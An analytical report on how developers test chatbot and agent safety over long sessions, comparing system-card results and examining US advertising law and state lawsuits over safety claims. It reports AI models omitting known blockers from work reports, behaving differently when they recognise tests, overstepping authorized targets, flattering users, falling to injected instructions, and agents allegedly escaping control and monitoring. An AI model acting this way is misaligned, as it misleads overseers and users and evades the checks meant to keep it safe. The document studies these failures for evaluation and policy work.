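OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) has a section on "blocker deception". According to Mowshowitz's review of the card, the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A user who might notice such an obstacle in a short session could miss it after a long one, when they may read only the report.

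Mowshowitz also notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor did. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the test will overstate how well it behaves in use. It is an open question whether a simulated conversation becomes easier to recognize as it goes on. A developer could examine this by checking for signs of recognition at different points in a session.

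### Anthropic's cards and an outside test

Anthropic reports single-turn and multi-turn results separately, which shows some differences that a combined score would hide, such as Claude Mythos 5.1's weaker results on single harmful requests. The card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic found performed similarly to Opus 4.8, also separates them. However, "multi-turn" is still a broad category that includes both a conversation of three messages and one of 300.

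Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the newest Claude models, Fable and Mythos, share the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. A test of the model without those safeguards would be closer to what approved Mythos customers get than to what other users get. The system card appears to cover chat and agents separately. In the outline given in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), one chapter covers safeguards and harmlessness, and the next covers agentic safety, including influence campaigns and malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads.

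Each developer designs its own tests, so scores can't be compared across developers. The best remedy so far is an outside evaluation that tests every company's models with the same simulated users. Transluce, a research organization, published one in August 2026 covering 77 model variants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymized information about how people seek mental health support from their chatbots, which Transluce used to make the simulated users more realistic. Those two companies and Google DeepMind also gave it special access to study how the consumer apps differ from the developer interfaces that most outsiders test.

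Transluce found that newer models respond much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes have trouble with creative writing and roleplay about suicide. The evaluation included more than 50,000 conversations and more than a million messages, an average of roughly 20 messages per conversation. If users wrote half of those, the model wrote about ten replies per conversation. Even the broadest independent test of these behaviors therefore mostly covers fairly short conversations, unless a small share of them were very long.

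### The same questions for three tests

The following table compares three of OpenAI's tests on the same set of questions. The first test produced the "over 95%" figure from October 2025. The third comes from the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which covers voice models that listen and speak at the same time. "Not given" means that the test's description doesn't include the answer.

| | Long conversations, October 2025 | Simulated users, August 2026 | Real voice prompts, July 2026 |
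|---|---|---|---|
| Session length | "Longer conversations"; no figure | "Extended conversations"; no figure | Not given |
| User's side | Conversations based on real-world scenarios | A language model playing an adversarial user | Recordings from users who agreed to share them |
| Memory and compaction | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Product or bare model | Not given | Model without system-level safeguards, at its lowest reasoning setting | Voice model able to pass work to other models, as in the product |
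| Sample size | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Selection of cases | Cases more likely to cause failure | Cases that existing models handled badly | Cases that existing voice models handled badly |
| Grader and its accuracy | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Uncertainty | Not given | States which changes are significant | States that two declines are not significant |
| Results by length | A chart, with a caption about how well safety holds up | Not given | Not given |
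| Change from previous version | "Safer"; no figure | Self-harm 96.7% → 90.1% | Self-harm 89% → 96%; emotional reliance 88% → 82% |

In the voice card, OpenAI compares the real prompts with a set it generated from its safety policies. On the generated prompts, the score for emotional reliance rose from 72% to 91%. On the real ones, it fell from 88% to 82%, although the fall was not significant. OpenAI says this is because real prompts often involve longer histories, more ambiguity and persistent attempts to steer the model. These results are a good reason not to rely on generated prompts alone, but they don't show that length was responsible, because the two sets differ in all these respects at once.

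Length is also harder to measure in voice sessions. GPT-Live doesn't wait for a clearly defined turn to end, so the number of turns is a poor measure, and a developer would do better to report minutes of conversation.

All three tests use cases that OpenAI expected models to fail. This lowers the absolute scores and can also make a new model look better than it is compared with an old one. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of prompts, independently of each other. On 100 prompts that the old model failed, the old model would score 0% and the new one about 90%. The actual bias is probably smaller, since models from the same company tend to fail on similar prompts. But it could account for part of the larger improvements, such as the rise from 27% to 92% in GPT-5's compliance on mental health in October 2025.

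### Over 95% reliability in longer conversations

In October 2025, OpenAI responded to the weakness it had admitted two months earlier. It wrote that it had created a new set of long conversations, based on real-world scenarios and chosen because they were more likely to cause failures. It estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability in longer conversations". According to the caption of the accompanying chart, the conversations were ones "asking for instructions for self-harm or suicide". The caption also describes the 3 October version of GPT-5 as safer, with safety that "holds up better" over long conversations.

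So the test apparently measured whether the model withheld dangerous instructions. It is not clear that it also measured whether the model still noticed a user's distress or suggested a crisis line after many messages, the example OpenAI had used in August. Moore and colleagues' later experiment with longer histories suggests that failing to support the user is the greater worry.

Elsewhere in the same post, OpenAI gives the number of replies that clinicians compared in each area (677, 630 and 507), says that each of the main automated tests contained more than 1,000 conversations, and reports how often the clinicians agreed. But for the long conversations, the text gives no sample size, length, grader or margin of error. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the formal document that accompanied the post, describes graders based on language models and lists before-and-after scores for 13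 categories of content, but it has no result for long conversations.

The word "reliability" is also ambiguous. Suppose the set consisted of 100 conversations with 50 model replies each. The figure of 95% could then mean any of the following:

- 95% of all replies were acceptable. There would be 250 bad replies, which could all fall in five conversations or be spread over all 100.
- 95% of conversations contained no bad reply. Five conversations would contain at least one.
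- 95% of final replies were acceptable. Five conversations would end badly, and the earlier replies would not count.

Under the first reading, every conversation could have contained at least one bad reply. The second would be a much stronger result. Sample size also matters. With 100 conversations, an observed rate of 95% is compatible with a true rate between about 89% and 98%.

The figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's other scores for the same model. In the addendum, the October model scored 89.0% on requests for self-harm instructions, below the 95% it achieved in long conversations on the same subject. The tests probably contained requests of different difficulty or counted different things, so the gap isn't evidence that the model became safer as conversations grew. The post and the addendum also differ on the August model. The post gives its compliance on suicide and self-harm as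 77%, while the addendum gives 87.4% for one self-harm test and 80.5% for another. Since 77% is lower than both, it can't be an average of the two and must come from different cases or different grading.

The statement is still useful because OpenAI had found a weakness, built a test from realistic and difficult cases, and reported a good result. Because the cases were hard, the model may well have withheld instructions more than 95% of the time in ordinary long conversations. The evidence would support a claim such as "in October 2025, our updated model did well on a difficult internal test of whether it withholds self-harm instructions in long conversations", but not "ChatGPT is 95% safe in long conversations". It is also not evidence about the models that have since replaced that version of GPT-5.

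OpenAI may have understated its evidence. In the card for GPT-5.1, the next model, OpenAI explained that its offline evaluations are "typically very long conversations" that already contain undesired replies from older models. If so, many scores that appear to come from short prompts actually come from long sessions in which the model had to recover from another model's mistakes. The tables don't state the lengths, so readers can't give OpenAI credit for this.

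### How settings change the result

A model's name isn't enough to identify the configuration behind a score. In August 2026, OpenAI had two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol in use at once, the new one in ChatGPT and the July one in its coding and office products. The August card distinguishes them by month, but many readers of the headline results will miss the distinction.

Reasoning settings matter too. Models can now spend more or less effort thinking before they reply, and in August OpenAI gave paying users a slider to control this. It ran its safety tests at the lowest setting, on the grounds that this represents the great majority of use. That is sensible for an average, but the result may not hold for someone who chooses a higher setting. The card for GPT-5.2, in which OpenAI compares the quick "Instant" and slower "Thinking" versions of two models, shows how far apart they can be:

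| Test | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 88.3% | 68.4% | 99.5% | 91.5% |
| Emotional reliance | 94.5% | 78.5% | 93.8% | 95.5% |
| Self-harm | 92.5% | 93.7% | 93.8% | 96.3% |

GPT-5.1 Thinking did 20 points worse than GPT-5.1 Instant on mental health and slightly better on self-harm. On emotional reliance, Thinking did much worse than Instant in GPT-5.1 and slightly better in GPT-5.2. These differences follow no general rule that would let a developer test one setting and infer the other's results. Cisco, a security vendor, has also found large differences between reasoning modes of one model.

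OpenAI's agent tests, by contrast, use the highest effort setting. On the test with planted targets, the card gives 55.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, whereas the launch page gave 48%. A different effort setting might explain the gap.

A product's instructions can change how often a model causes unintended outcomes, such as unauthorized purchases or data leaks. In simulated office work, GPT-5.6 Sol caused one in 18.8% of tasks, but in only 8.0% when given a policy on when to ask for the user's approval. With the same policy, Astra's rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. The rates with and without the policy are both useful because OpenAI's own users get the policy by default, while a company that builds on the bare model might not use it. For a long session, readers would also need to know whether the policy stayed in context after compaction.

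Anthropic tests its models with and without the Claude.ai system prompt for a similar reason, and reports that the prompt's safety instructions improved Mythos 5.1's responses. OpenAI has begun to make similar comparisons for information carried between sessions. It tested Astra on conversations in which no single message reveals that the user intends harm, both with and without "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. This is one of the few results in any card that bear on memory, and it concerns a safeguard. Developers should also compare models with and without ordinary memory, which stores a user's opinions and preferences and made models more sycophantic in outside experiments.

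### Reasons for publishing less

Some reasons for leaving details out of a system card are good ones, but they apply to different details.

The most serious reason to withhold results on long sessions is the risk of misuse. If a card showed that a model's refusals of weapons requests weakened after 40 replies, an attacker would learn how long to persist. A developer could reasonably withhold that curve, or publish it only after fixing the problem. But publishing the number and length of the sessions would help an attacker very little. OpenAI already publishes similar results for attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads. Its card uses 1,810 such attacks from the security company Gray Swan and reports the chance that at least one attempt succeeds within 1, 10 or 15 tries. Within 15 tries, the chance was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra. Since a card can include the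 risk from persistent attackers, it can also include the risk to a lonely user in a long conversation, where there is usually no attacker who could use the information.

If a developer publishes its test conversations, other developers might train on them, deliberately or not, which would make later scores meaningless. Real conversations also contain private information. A developer can deal with both problems by keeping the conversations secret and describing how it chose them, and it can publish a separate set for others to use. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) announced such a set in September, an open benchmark developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. For jailbreaks, OpenAI generated half of its fixed test prompts with an attacker that it had not used for training, which gives some protection against a model that has merely learned the test.

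Cost is a weaker excuse for not testing long sessions than it seems, at least for chats. The chat in the earlier example has 150 messages from each side and about 60,000 tokens. The model rereads the conversation before each reply, so it reads about 4.5 million tokens in total and writes about 50,000. At Claude Fable 5.2's list prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, one such session would cost about $38, and 300 would cost around $11,000. The simulated user and the grader would add to this, but caching would reduce it, and a developer doesn't pay its own list prices.

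Long agent runs are more expensive. At the same price, a nonstop 48-hour run of 8.6 million tokens would cost about $350, and 300 such runs would cost more than $100,000. Rereading a large context at every step could multiply these costs several times. Cost is therefore a fair reason for developers to run fewer long agent tests, but it doesn't justify leaving out how many they ran.

Tests also go out of date. Anthropic says in its Claude Sonnet 5 card that it updated one of its multi-turn test suites to keep pace with changing threats. OpenAI describes its August jailbreak results as "directional rather than definitive" because it was still changing the test. Products change quickly as well. Between 3 September and 17 November 2026, OpenAI published the Astra card, two appendices to it on further models and agents, the October update, the Terra addendum and the GPT-6.2 card. Its *Deployment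 safety* page also lists an update for GPT-6 Luna dated 29 October. Developers can hardly rerun thousands of long sessions every two weeks to keep up with such changes.

They can, however, record which version they tested and when. OpenAI's change logs are a good example. Nineteen days after releasing Astra, the company corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark because it had configured the test wrongly. The published correction showed readers which figures to discard. The August card also lists side-by-side results from the same tests rerun on several earlier versions, so readers can follow changes over several months even though scores from different cards aren't comparable.

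Developers may also leave out long-session results because they make a model look worse, though they are unlikely to say so. A company that reports a failure rate of 2% in short sessions and 12% in very long ones looks worse than a competitor that reports a single average of 3%, even if the first company's model is better. No developer gains much by reporting these results first. This is an argument for a common format with a long-session column that every developer either fills in or visibly leaves empty.

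### What to report

A test result for long sessions should come with the following information:

1. The exact model version, the date, the reasoning setting, and whether the test used the consumer product or the bare model.
2. The median and maximum length of the sessions, in tokens and in model replies, or in hours for agents and minutes for voice.
3. Who or what played the user, and whether the tested model wrote all the earlier replies itself.
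4. Whether memory and compaction were on, and how often compaction took place.
5. The number of sessions, the number of different scenarios, and how the developer chose them.
6. The behavior that counted as a failure, and whether the score is a share of replies, sessions or final replies.
7. Who or what graded the replies, and how often the grader missed failures or raised false alarms when people checked it.
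8. A margin of error that takes account of related replies and scenarios.
9. The result for each range of session length, with the number of sessions that reached it.
10. The previous version's result on the same test.

xAI's statement that its safeguards curtail "a majority of the risk" would fail at the sixth item, because it has no unit. OpenAI's 95% would fail at several, although the company must have most of the answers in its records.

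A complete entry need not be long. The following one is invented:

> We tested the September version of the model in our consumer app, at the default reasoning setting, with memory off. A language model played a user who asked for self-harm instructions in 600 conversations, each based on a different scenario that our clinicians wrote. Every conversation had 150 model replies and about 60,000 tokens, so compaction never occurred. Nine conversations (1.5%; 95% confidence interval 0.7% to 2.8%) contained at least one reply that gave such instructions. The first failure came in replies 1–50 in two conversations, 51–100 in three and 101–150 in four. Clinicians read every flagged conversation and 200 others, and found no missed failures in those 200. The previous version failed in 21 of the same 600 scenarios.

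## Advertising law and the lawsuits over safety claims

In the United States, companies that advertise a product must have evidence for what they claim about it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces this requirement under section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws, and in 2026 at least eleven of them sued OpenAI under such laws. These laws affect whether a developer can claim without qualification that a model is safe after testing it only in short sessions, although they don't mention long sessions specifically.

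### How the FTC reads a claim

In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) defines a deceptive statement, omission or practice as one that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choice of a product or their conduct toward it. The agency doesn't have to show that the claim deceived anyone. A claim about a free chatbot can also be material, for instance if it affects whether parents let a child use it.

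The FTC judges an advertisement by its net impression, looking at "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". Accurate text further down may not correct a misleading headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. If reasonable people could read a claim in two ways and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. But the seller is not liable for unreasonable misunderstandings, such as the FTC's example of a buyer who thinks all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

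OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra gives a 0% rate for overstepping authorized targets, but the company's warning about that figure appears only in the system card. A caveat in a separate document may not correct the impression that a launch page leaves, which could matter for claims about long agent runs.

When a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC also considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. For example, it assumes that doctors read drug advertising with more knowledge than the general public. It might therefore expect engineers who buy an agent to consult the system card, but it is very unlikely to expect that of a parent or a distressed teenager.

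Developers have no general duty under this doctrine to publish every weakness. The FTC accepts that an omission can be lawful even if the missing information would have helped consumers. An omission is deceptive when it leaves people misled by what the seller has told them or by what they reasonably expect. A company that describes its safeguards for suicidal users but leaves out their limits therefore takes a greater legal risk than one that never mentions the subject. Saying nothing still carries some risk, because selling a product implies that it is fit for the purposes for which it is sold.

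### Evidence before the claim

In *Pfizer*, a 1972 case about advertising for a sunburn remedy, the FTC warned that a company violates section 5 of the FTC Act if it makes a claim without a reasonable basis, even if the product works as advertised. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a legal commentary on the decision, predicted that the agency would challenge unsupported claims as well as false ones.

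In a policy statement, the FTC (1984) reaffirmed that advertisers must have evidence for an objective claim, called substantiation, before making it. The FTC reasoned that an objective claim implies the advertiser has grounds for it, so an advertiser without grounds misleads people about the evidence even if the claim turns out to be correct. The rule also covers claims that an ad only implies, as long as that interpretation of the ad is reasonable.

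A developer must have evidence for a claim before making it. If a developer announces in June that its chatbot behaves well over 300 messages, but runs its first test of that length in September, it has broken this rule even if the chatbot passes. The FTC may consider the September result when deciding whether to bring a case or how broad an order to seek, but the developer is still liable.

The amount of evidence depends on six considerations, which lawyers call the Pfizer factors, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Claims Must Be Substantiated* (2024). The following table applies them to the claim "our chatbot directs suicidal users to professional help", with no limit on the length of the conversation:

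| Factor | Application to the claim |
|---|---|
| Type of claim | A specific claim about safety that users can't easily check |
| Product | A chatbot that people in crisis use alone |
| Consequences if the claim is false | A parent may rely on a safeguard that fails |
| Benefits if the claim is true | People who would not have sought help may find it |
| Cost of the evidence | About $11,000 at list prices for 300 chats of 150 replies each, plus the simulated user and the grader |
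| Amount of evidence that experts consider reasonable | No accepted standard for the length or number of sessions |

The possible consequences and the modest cost are reasons to demand strong evidence, but the benefits are a reason not to demand so much that developers stop making true and useful claims. The main difficulty in enforcing the rule is the lack of an expert standard. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), Crowell & Moring describes the standards for AI performance claims as still developing and expects them to require information about a model's testing and training.

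The FTC has generally required "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for claims about health, safety or effectiveness, as it explained in a policy statement on homeopathic drugs. This means tests or studies that qualified people have carried out objectively, using methods their profession accepts. A developer's internal test could qualify, but only for claims about conversations of the lengths it covered.

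The rule is stricter for advertisers that cite their evidence. A company that writes "tests prove" must have at least the support its wording states or implies. OpenAI's October 2025 statement that its models "maintained over 95% reliability in longer conversations" would probably count as such a claim. OpenAI did have a test, so it may well satisfy the rule if people read the statement narrowly. If reasonable readers took the statement to mean that 95% of long conversations contain no harmful reply, OpenAI would need evidence of that.

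Governments are the main enforcers of substantiation, the requirement that advertisers have evidence for their claims. Private plaintiffs can't sue under the FTC Act. In California, the attorney general can demand an advertiser's evidence, but a private plaintiff has to prove that the claim was false or misleading. Families who sue over a death therefore can't win a false-advertising claim just by showing that a developer never tested long conversations.

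### "Designed to" when the developer knows of a weakness

The FTC generally doesn't pursue honest opinions if consumers understand their source and limits. It also generally doesn't pursue puffery, meaning exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. But context can turn praise into a claim. A company that called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" could not excuse the phrase as puffery, because its other exaggerated claims encouraged people to believe that the antenna was superior.

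"Our chatbot is designed to direct suicidal users to help" makes a factual claim about a specific behavior, so it is neither opinion nor puffery. A developer might publish this sentence without mentioning conversation length, even though its staff know that the safeguard weakens after many messages. The sentence may be literally true, but a reasonable parent would infer that the safeguard works in normal use, including conversations that last all evening.

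The developer's evidence supports this implied claim for short conversations but weighs against it for long ones. Materiality would be easy to establish because the FTC treats safety information as material. The FTC also presumes an omission is material if the seller knew, or should have known, that ordinary consumers would need the information to evaluate the product.

On these facts, the FTC would have a fairly strong case, but much would depend on the size of the weakness. The implied claim would still be roughly true if the safeguard worked 99% of the time in short chats and 98% in long ones, but not if it worked only 60% of the time in long ones. A developer that retested after an update and found the weakness gone could drop the qualification.

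A developer's obvious defense is that it disclosed the limit. In August 2025, OpenAI published a page that described its safeguards and admitted that they can weaken in long conversations, so anyone who read the whole page learned of the limit. That page helps OpenAI much less if an advertisement elsewhere omits the limit. The FTC also warns that a seller may break the law by deceiving a buyer at first contact, even if the buyer later learns the truth. A break reminder several hours into a conversation comes too late for a parent who has already chosen the product, and it doesn't mention that the safeguards may have weakened.

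Admitting a problem also makes a company's later unqualified claims riskier. After August 2025, OpenAI could not plausibly argue that it was unaware of the problem, whereas a competitor that had never tested long conversations might try to. The law reduces this advantage of not testing, because it holds sellers responsible for what they should have known and because a company with no long tests has no reasonable basis for an implied claim about long conversations.

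### The Workado order

The FTC's case against Workado is its closest parallel to a claim about long sessions tested only on short chats, though it did not involve safety. Workado sold software for detecting AI-written text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the company claimed over 98% accuracy on all types of AI-generated text. The FTC alleged that it had no competent and reliable evidence for this. The underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned only to classify academic writing, while Workado's users submitted marketing content. In testing, it was about 53% accurate on non-academic AI-generated text, little better than chance.

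The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*, two days after OpenAI published its statement about long conversations. The commissioners voted 3–0, and the FTC lists these duties for Workado:

- It may not advertise the effectiveness of an AI detection product unless the claim is not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence at the time.
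- It must keep the evidence.
- It must email eligible customers about the order and the settlement.
- It must send the FTC reports on its compliance.

The proposed order required the evidence to be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". Timeliness would matter for a chatbot too, since a test of last year's model is weak support for a claim about this year's. The proposed order also required Workado to post a description of its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim, although the FTC's summary of the final order doesn't mention this requirement. Workado settled, so no court has ruled on the allegations.

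A developer makes a similar mistake if it measures safety in ten-message chats and lets the public apply the result to 300-message ones. In both cases, the company tests a product under one set of conditions and sells it for use under others. A high score on short chats can't by itself support a claim about chats of every length, just as 98% accuracy on academic text could not support a claim about all text.

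The comparison with Workado is imperfect. Workado gave a number and explicitly extended it to all types of text. A developer that writes "designed to" gives no number and leaves the reader to infer the scope, so the FTC would first have to establish what the claim implies. The FTC also had a measurement of how badly Workado's tool did on other text. For most chatbots, nobody outside the company has a comparable figure for very long sessions. Longer sessions also don't necessarily make a model less safe. In Nicholls and colleagues' experiment, a longer history made GPT-5.2 more protective. A missing long-session test means that evidence is lacking, but it doesn't show that the product is unsafe.

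The Workado tool also failed at its main use, whereas very long chats may be a small part of a chatbot's use. A claim based on an average over all conversations could therefore be nearly accurate overall but badly wrong for the heaviest users. The FTC would have a stronger case against a company that marketed its product for long use, as companies do with companion chatbots and agents that work for days.

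### Florida and the eight states

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June in Highlands County, names five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman, the chief executive. News From The States reported that it begins with a screenshot of ChatGPT's parental controls page containing the words "Built with safety in mind", to which the attorney general responds, "Not so." Florida also challenges OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", its assurances to parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, and advertisements that show ChatGPT helping with health or running a farm without warning that it can make mistakes.

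Florida alleges that OpenAI switched on a memory feature by default, and that this let ChatGPT reinforce whatever users had told it and drew them into more conversation. It also alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter people and prolong conversations because this produces training data and paid subscriptions. Its main example is Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT allegedly persuaded over several weeks that he had made a mathematical discovery. According to the complaint, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

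These figures are averages, so they don't show whether ChatGPT's behavior changed as the conversation grew. On prolonged use, Florida alleges that the product encourages long conversations, not that its safeguards weaken during them. OpenAI's August 2025 admission would have supported an allegation that safeguards weaken, which would also be easier to connect to particular safety claims.

The state is also suing for negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). It seeks civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

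On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The suits share counsel and contain large identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states mainly allege that OpenAI had no basis for telling people, especially parents, that its products were safe. They also dispute that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable", and say the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+ helped make it appear safe.

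Bernard and Hendrix's summary of the allegations does not list session length or memory as a separate ground. The closest allegation is that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitated human emotion to build dependency. Dependency would usually involve long or repeated use, but a state could prove this allegation without showing that a chatbot's replies get worse as a session grows.

The eight states are asking courts to order changes to ChatGPT and award civil penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). These suits and Florida's were all pending when Bernard and Hendrix wrote on 18 October. Later that month, Texas sued OpenAI and Altman under its consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT gave harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

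### California and the FTC

California's suit concerns agents that OpenAI was testing internally. The California Attorney General filed the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The attorney general says OpenAI's assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments were misleading, citing the Hugging Face intrusion and OpenAI's alleged admission that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

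The length of the run matters here because of monitoring, not drift. California alleges that the intrusion lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI claims it learned of the intrusion only when Hugging Face reported it days later. A long run gives a monitor many chances to notice a problem, so missing all of them is stronger evidence against a claim of constant oversight than missing one brief event. If California can prove these facts, its case may be easier than Florida's, because monitoring records can contradict a claim about monitoring more directly than a bad conversation can contradict a claim about design. California would still have to show what OpenAI promised and that the promise covered these tests. The suit was less than three weeks old in early December.

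The FTC is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. It opened the inquiry during the summer and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Curi (2026), citing an unnamed source, reported in *Scoop* that on 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. The agency requested documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials.

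The subpoenas demand evidence without making accusations. The FTC hasn't identified the statements it is examining, and Curi doesn't mention session length or memory. But the agency could use the marketing materials and safeguard records to compare each claim with the evidence the company had when it made the claim. A developer with dated test results by session length would be in a much better position than one that had to reconstruct them.

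### OpenAI's replies and possible defenses

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by saying it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections". It listed parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections in the model, and said that "no system can be perfect". This is a reasonable reply to the charge that OpenAI neglected safety, but it doesn't address whether the company's earlier claims were accurate. A general remark about imperfection may not correct a specific misleading claim. "Industry-leading" is also a comparison that OpenAI may have to support.

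In court, OpenAI could argue that its statements were true, citing the more than 100 referrals to help that it counts in the Raine case. It could also argue that it disclosed their limits on its August 2025 page. The states would answer that a literally true statement can still mislead, and that most parents never saw that page.

OpenAI could also argue that many of the statements express aspirations and promise nothing. How well this works depends on the wording:

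| Statement under attack | Who attacks it | Is it only an aspiration? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's parental controls are "built with safety in mind" | Florida | Probably, if it stood alone. Beside a description of specific controls, parents may take it more seriously |
| Safety is "core to our mission" | Florida | Largely. Internal records showing that OpenAI did not believe it could still make it deceptive |
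| The app is suitable from age 12 or 13 | Eight states | No. Parents can reasonably treat an age rating as a judgment about the product |
| OpenAI monitors its models and tests them in secure environments | California | No. It describes what the company does |

None of these statements mentions session length. A state could argue that the age rating covers the way 13-year-olds actually use the app, including long conversations. The phrase "core to our mission" would be hard to interpret as a claim about session length.

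Defendants are also likely to dispute causation, as in the Raine case. A person's illness, circumstances and other influences make it hard to prove that a chatbot caused a death. This difficulty could be a serious obstacle to Florida's negligence and strict liability claims. Causation matters less in a deception case, because under the FTC's standard an advertising claim only has to be likely to mislead. Florida's courts may take the same approach, since the state's legislature has told them to give great weight to the FTC's interpretations. Causation could still affect how much money a state recovers for consumers.

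Finally, OpenAI could invoke the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech. This is a weak defense for ordinary advertising, because the Supreme Court held in *Central Hudson* (1980) that misleading commercial speech is not protected. System cards and research posts are a harder case, because OpenAI could argue that they contribute to a scientific debate and are not advertisements. There is also a good policy reason for caution, since developers might publish fewer test results if each one could become the basis of a lawsuit.

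ChatGPT's replies raise a separate free speech issue. In May 2025, early in a lawsuit against the companion service Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. If higher courts decide that it is, states may find it harder to obtain orders that change what ChatGPT tells users. Such a ruling would have less effect on orders about how OpenAI advertises the product.

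No court appears to have decided whether "designed to" implies that a safeguard works in long conversations, or how many long sessions a developer must test before making such a claim. It also seems undecided whether a system card counts as advertising, and whether an admission in one blog post qualifies the claims a company makes elsewhere. Rulings in the state suits could resolve some of these questions, but the suits may end in settlements that resolve none of them, as the Workado case did.

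### The same claim in the EU and the UK

A "designed to" claim that omits a known weakness would face similar objections in Europe. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading statements and omissions likely to lead the average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise make. If a company could foresee that a practice would particularly affect people vulnerable because of age or mental illness, authorities judge the practice by its effect on an average member of that group. Courts and authorities can require a company to prove its factual claims and treat a claim as inaccurate if the proof is missing or inadequate. The UK advertising industry's code is closer to the American rule because it requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them. Misleading omissions also violate British consumer law, and since April 2025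 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for such violations without going to court.

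## Disclosure laws, outside audit and safety cases

Deception law applies to claims that a company chooses to make. Newer AI laws also require developers to publish certain information or keep it ready for inspectors, and a few regulate long use directly. The following table shows how far the main ones deal with long sessions:

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Session length | Multi-turn testing | Memory | Main gaps |
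|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | No | No | Harm to individual users |
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Break reminder every three hours for known minors | No | Only indirectly, in a definition | Work agents; most harms other than self-harm |
| California SB 1119 | Signed; main duties start July 2027 | One hour per session and two per day, by default | Suggests limits on multi-turn conversations, but requires no test of them | Off by default | Adults |
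| New York companion law | In force since November 2025 | Notice every three hours | No | Only in a definition | Work agents; harms other than self-harm |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | No | No | No | Harm to individual users |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force for general-purpose models since August 2025 | No figure | No required test | No required test | Most harm to individual users |

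None of these laws makes a developer report how long its test conversations were.

### Laws about catastrophic risk

SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Before releasing such a model, the developer must publish a transparency report with basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report.

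The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the definition of that risk, which requires a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. In that incident, the model must either give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

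The prohibition therefore doesn't cover a false claim that a chatbot still directs suicidal users to help after 300 messages, however many people rely on the claim. It might cover a claim about long agent runs, such as a developer's statement that its agents can't leave their sandbox during runs of several days when it knows that one has. That statement would concern a model evading control, but the attorney general would still have to connect it to a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

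SB 53 is more lenient than the FTC's rule that advertisers must have evidence before they make a claim. It exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Legislators added this exemption by amendment and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a committee analysis for the California Legislature. The penalty clause names only large developers, so it is unclear what penalty, if any, a smaller one would face.

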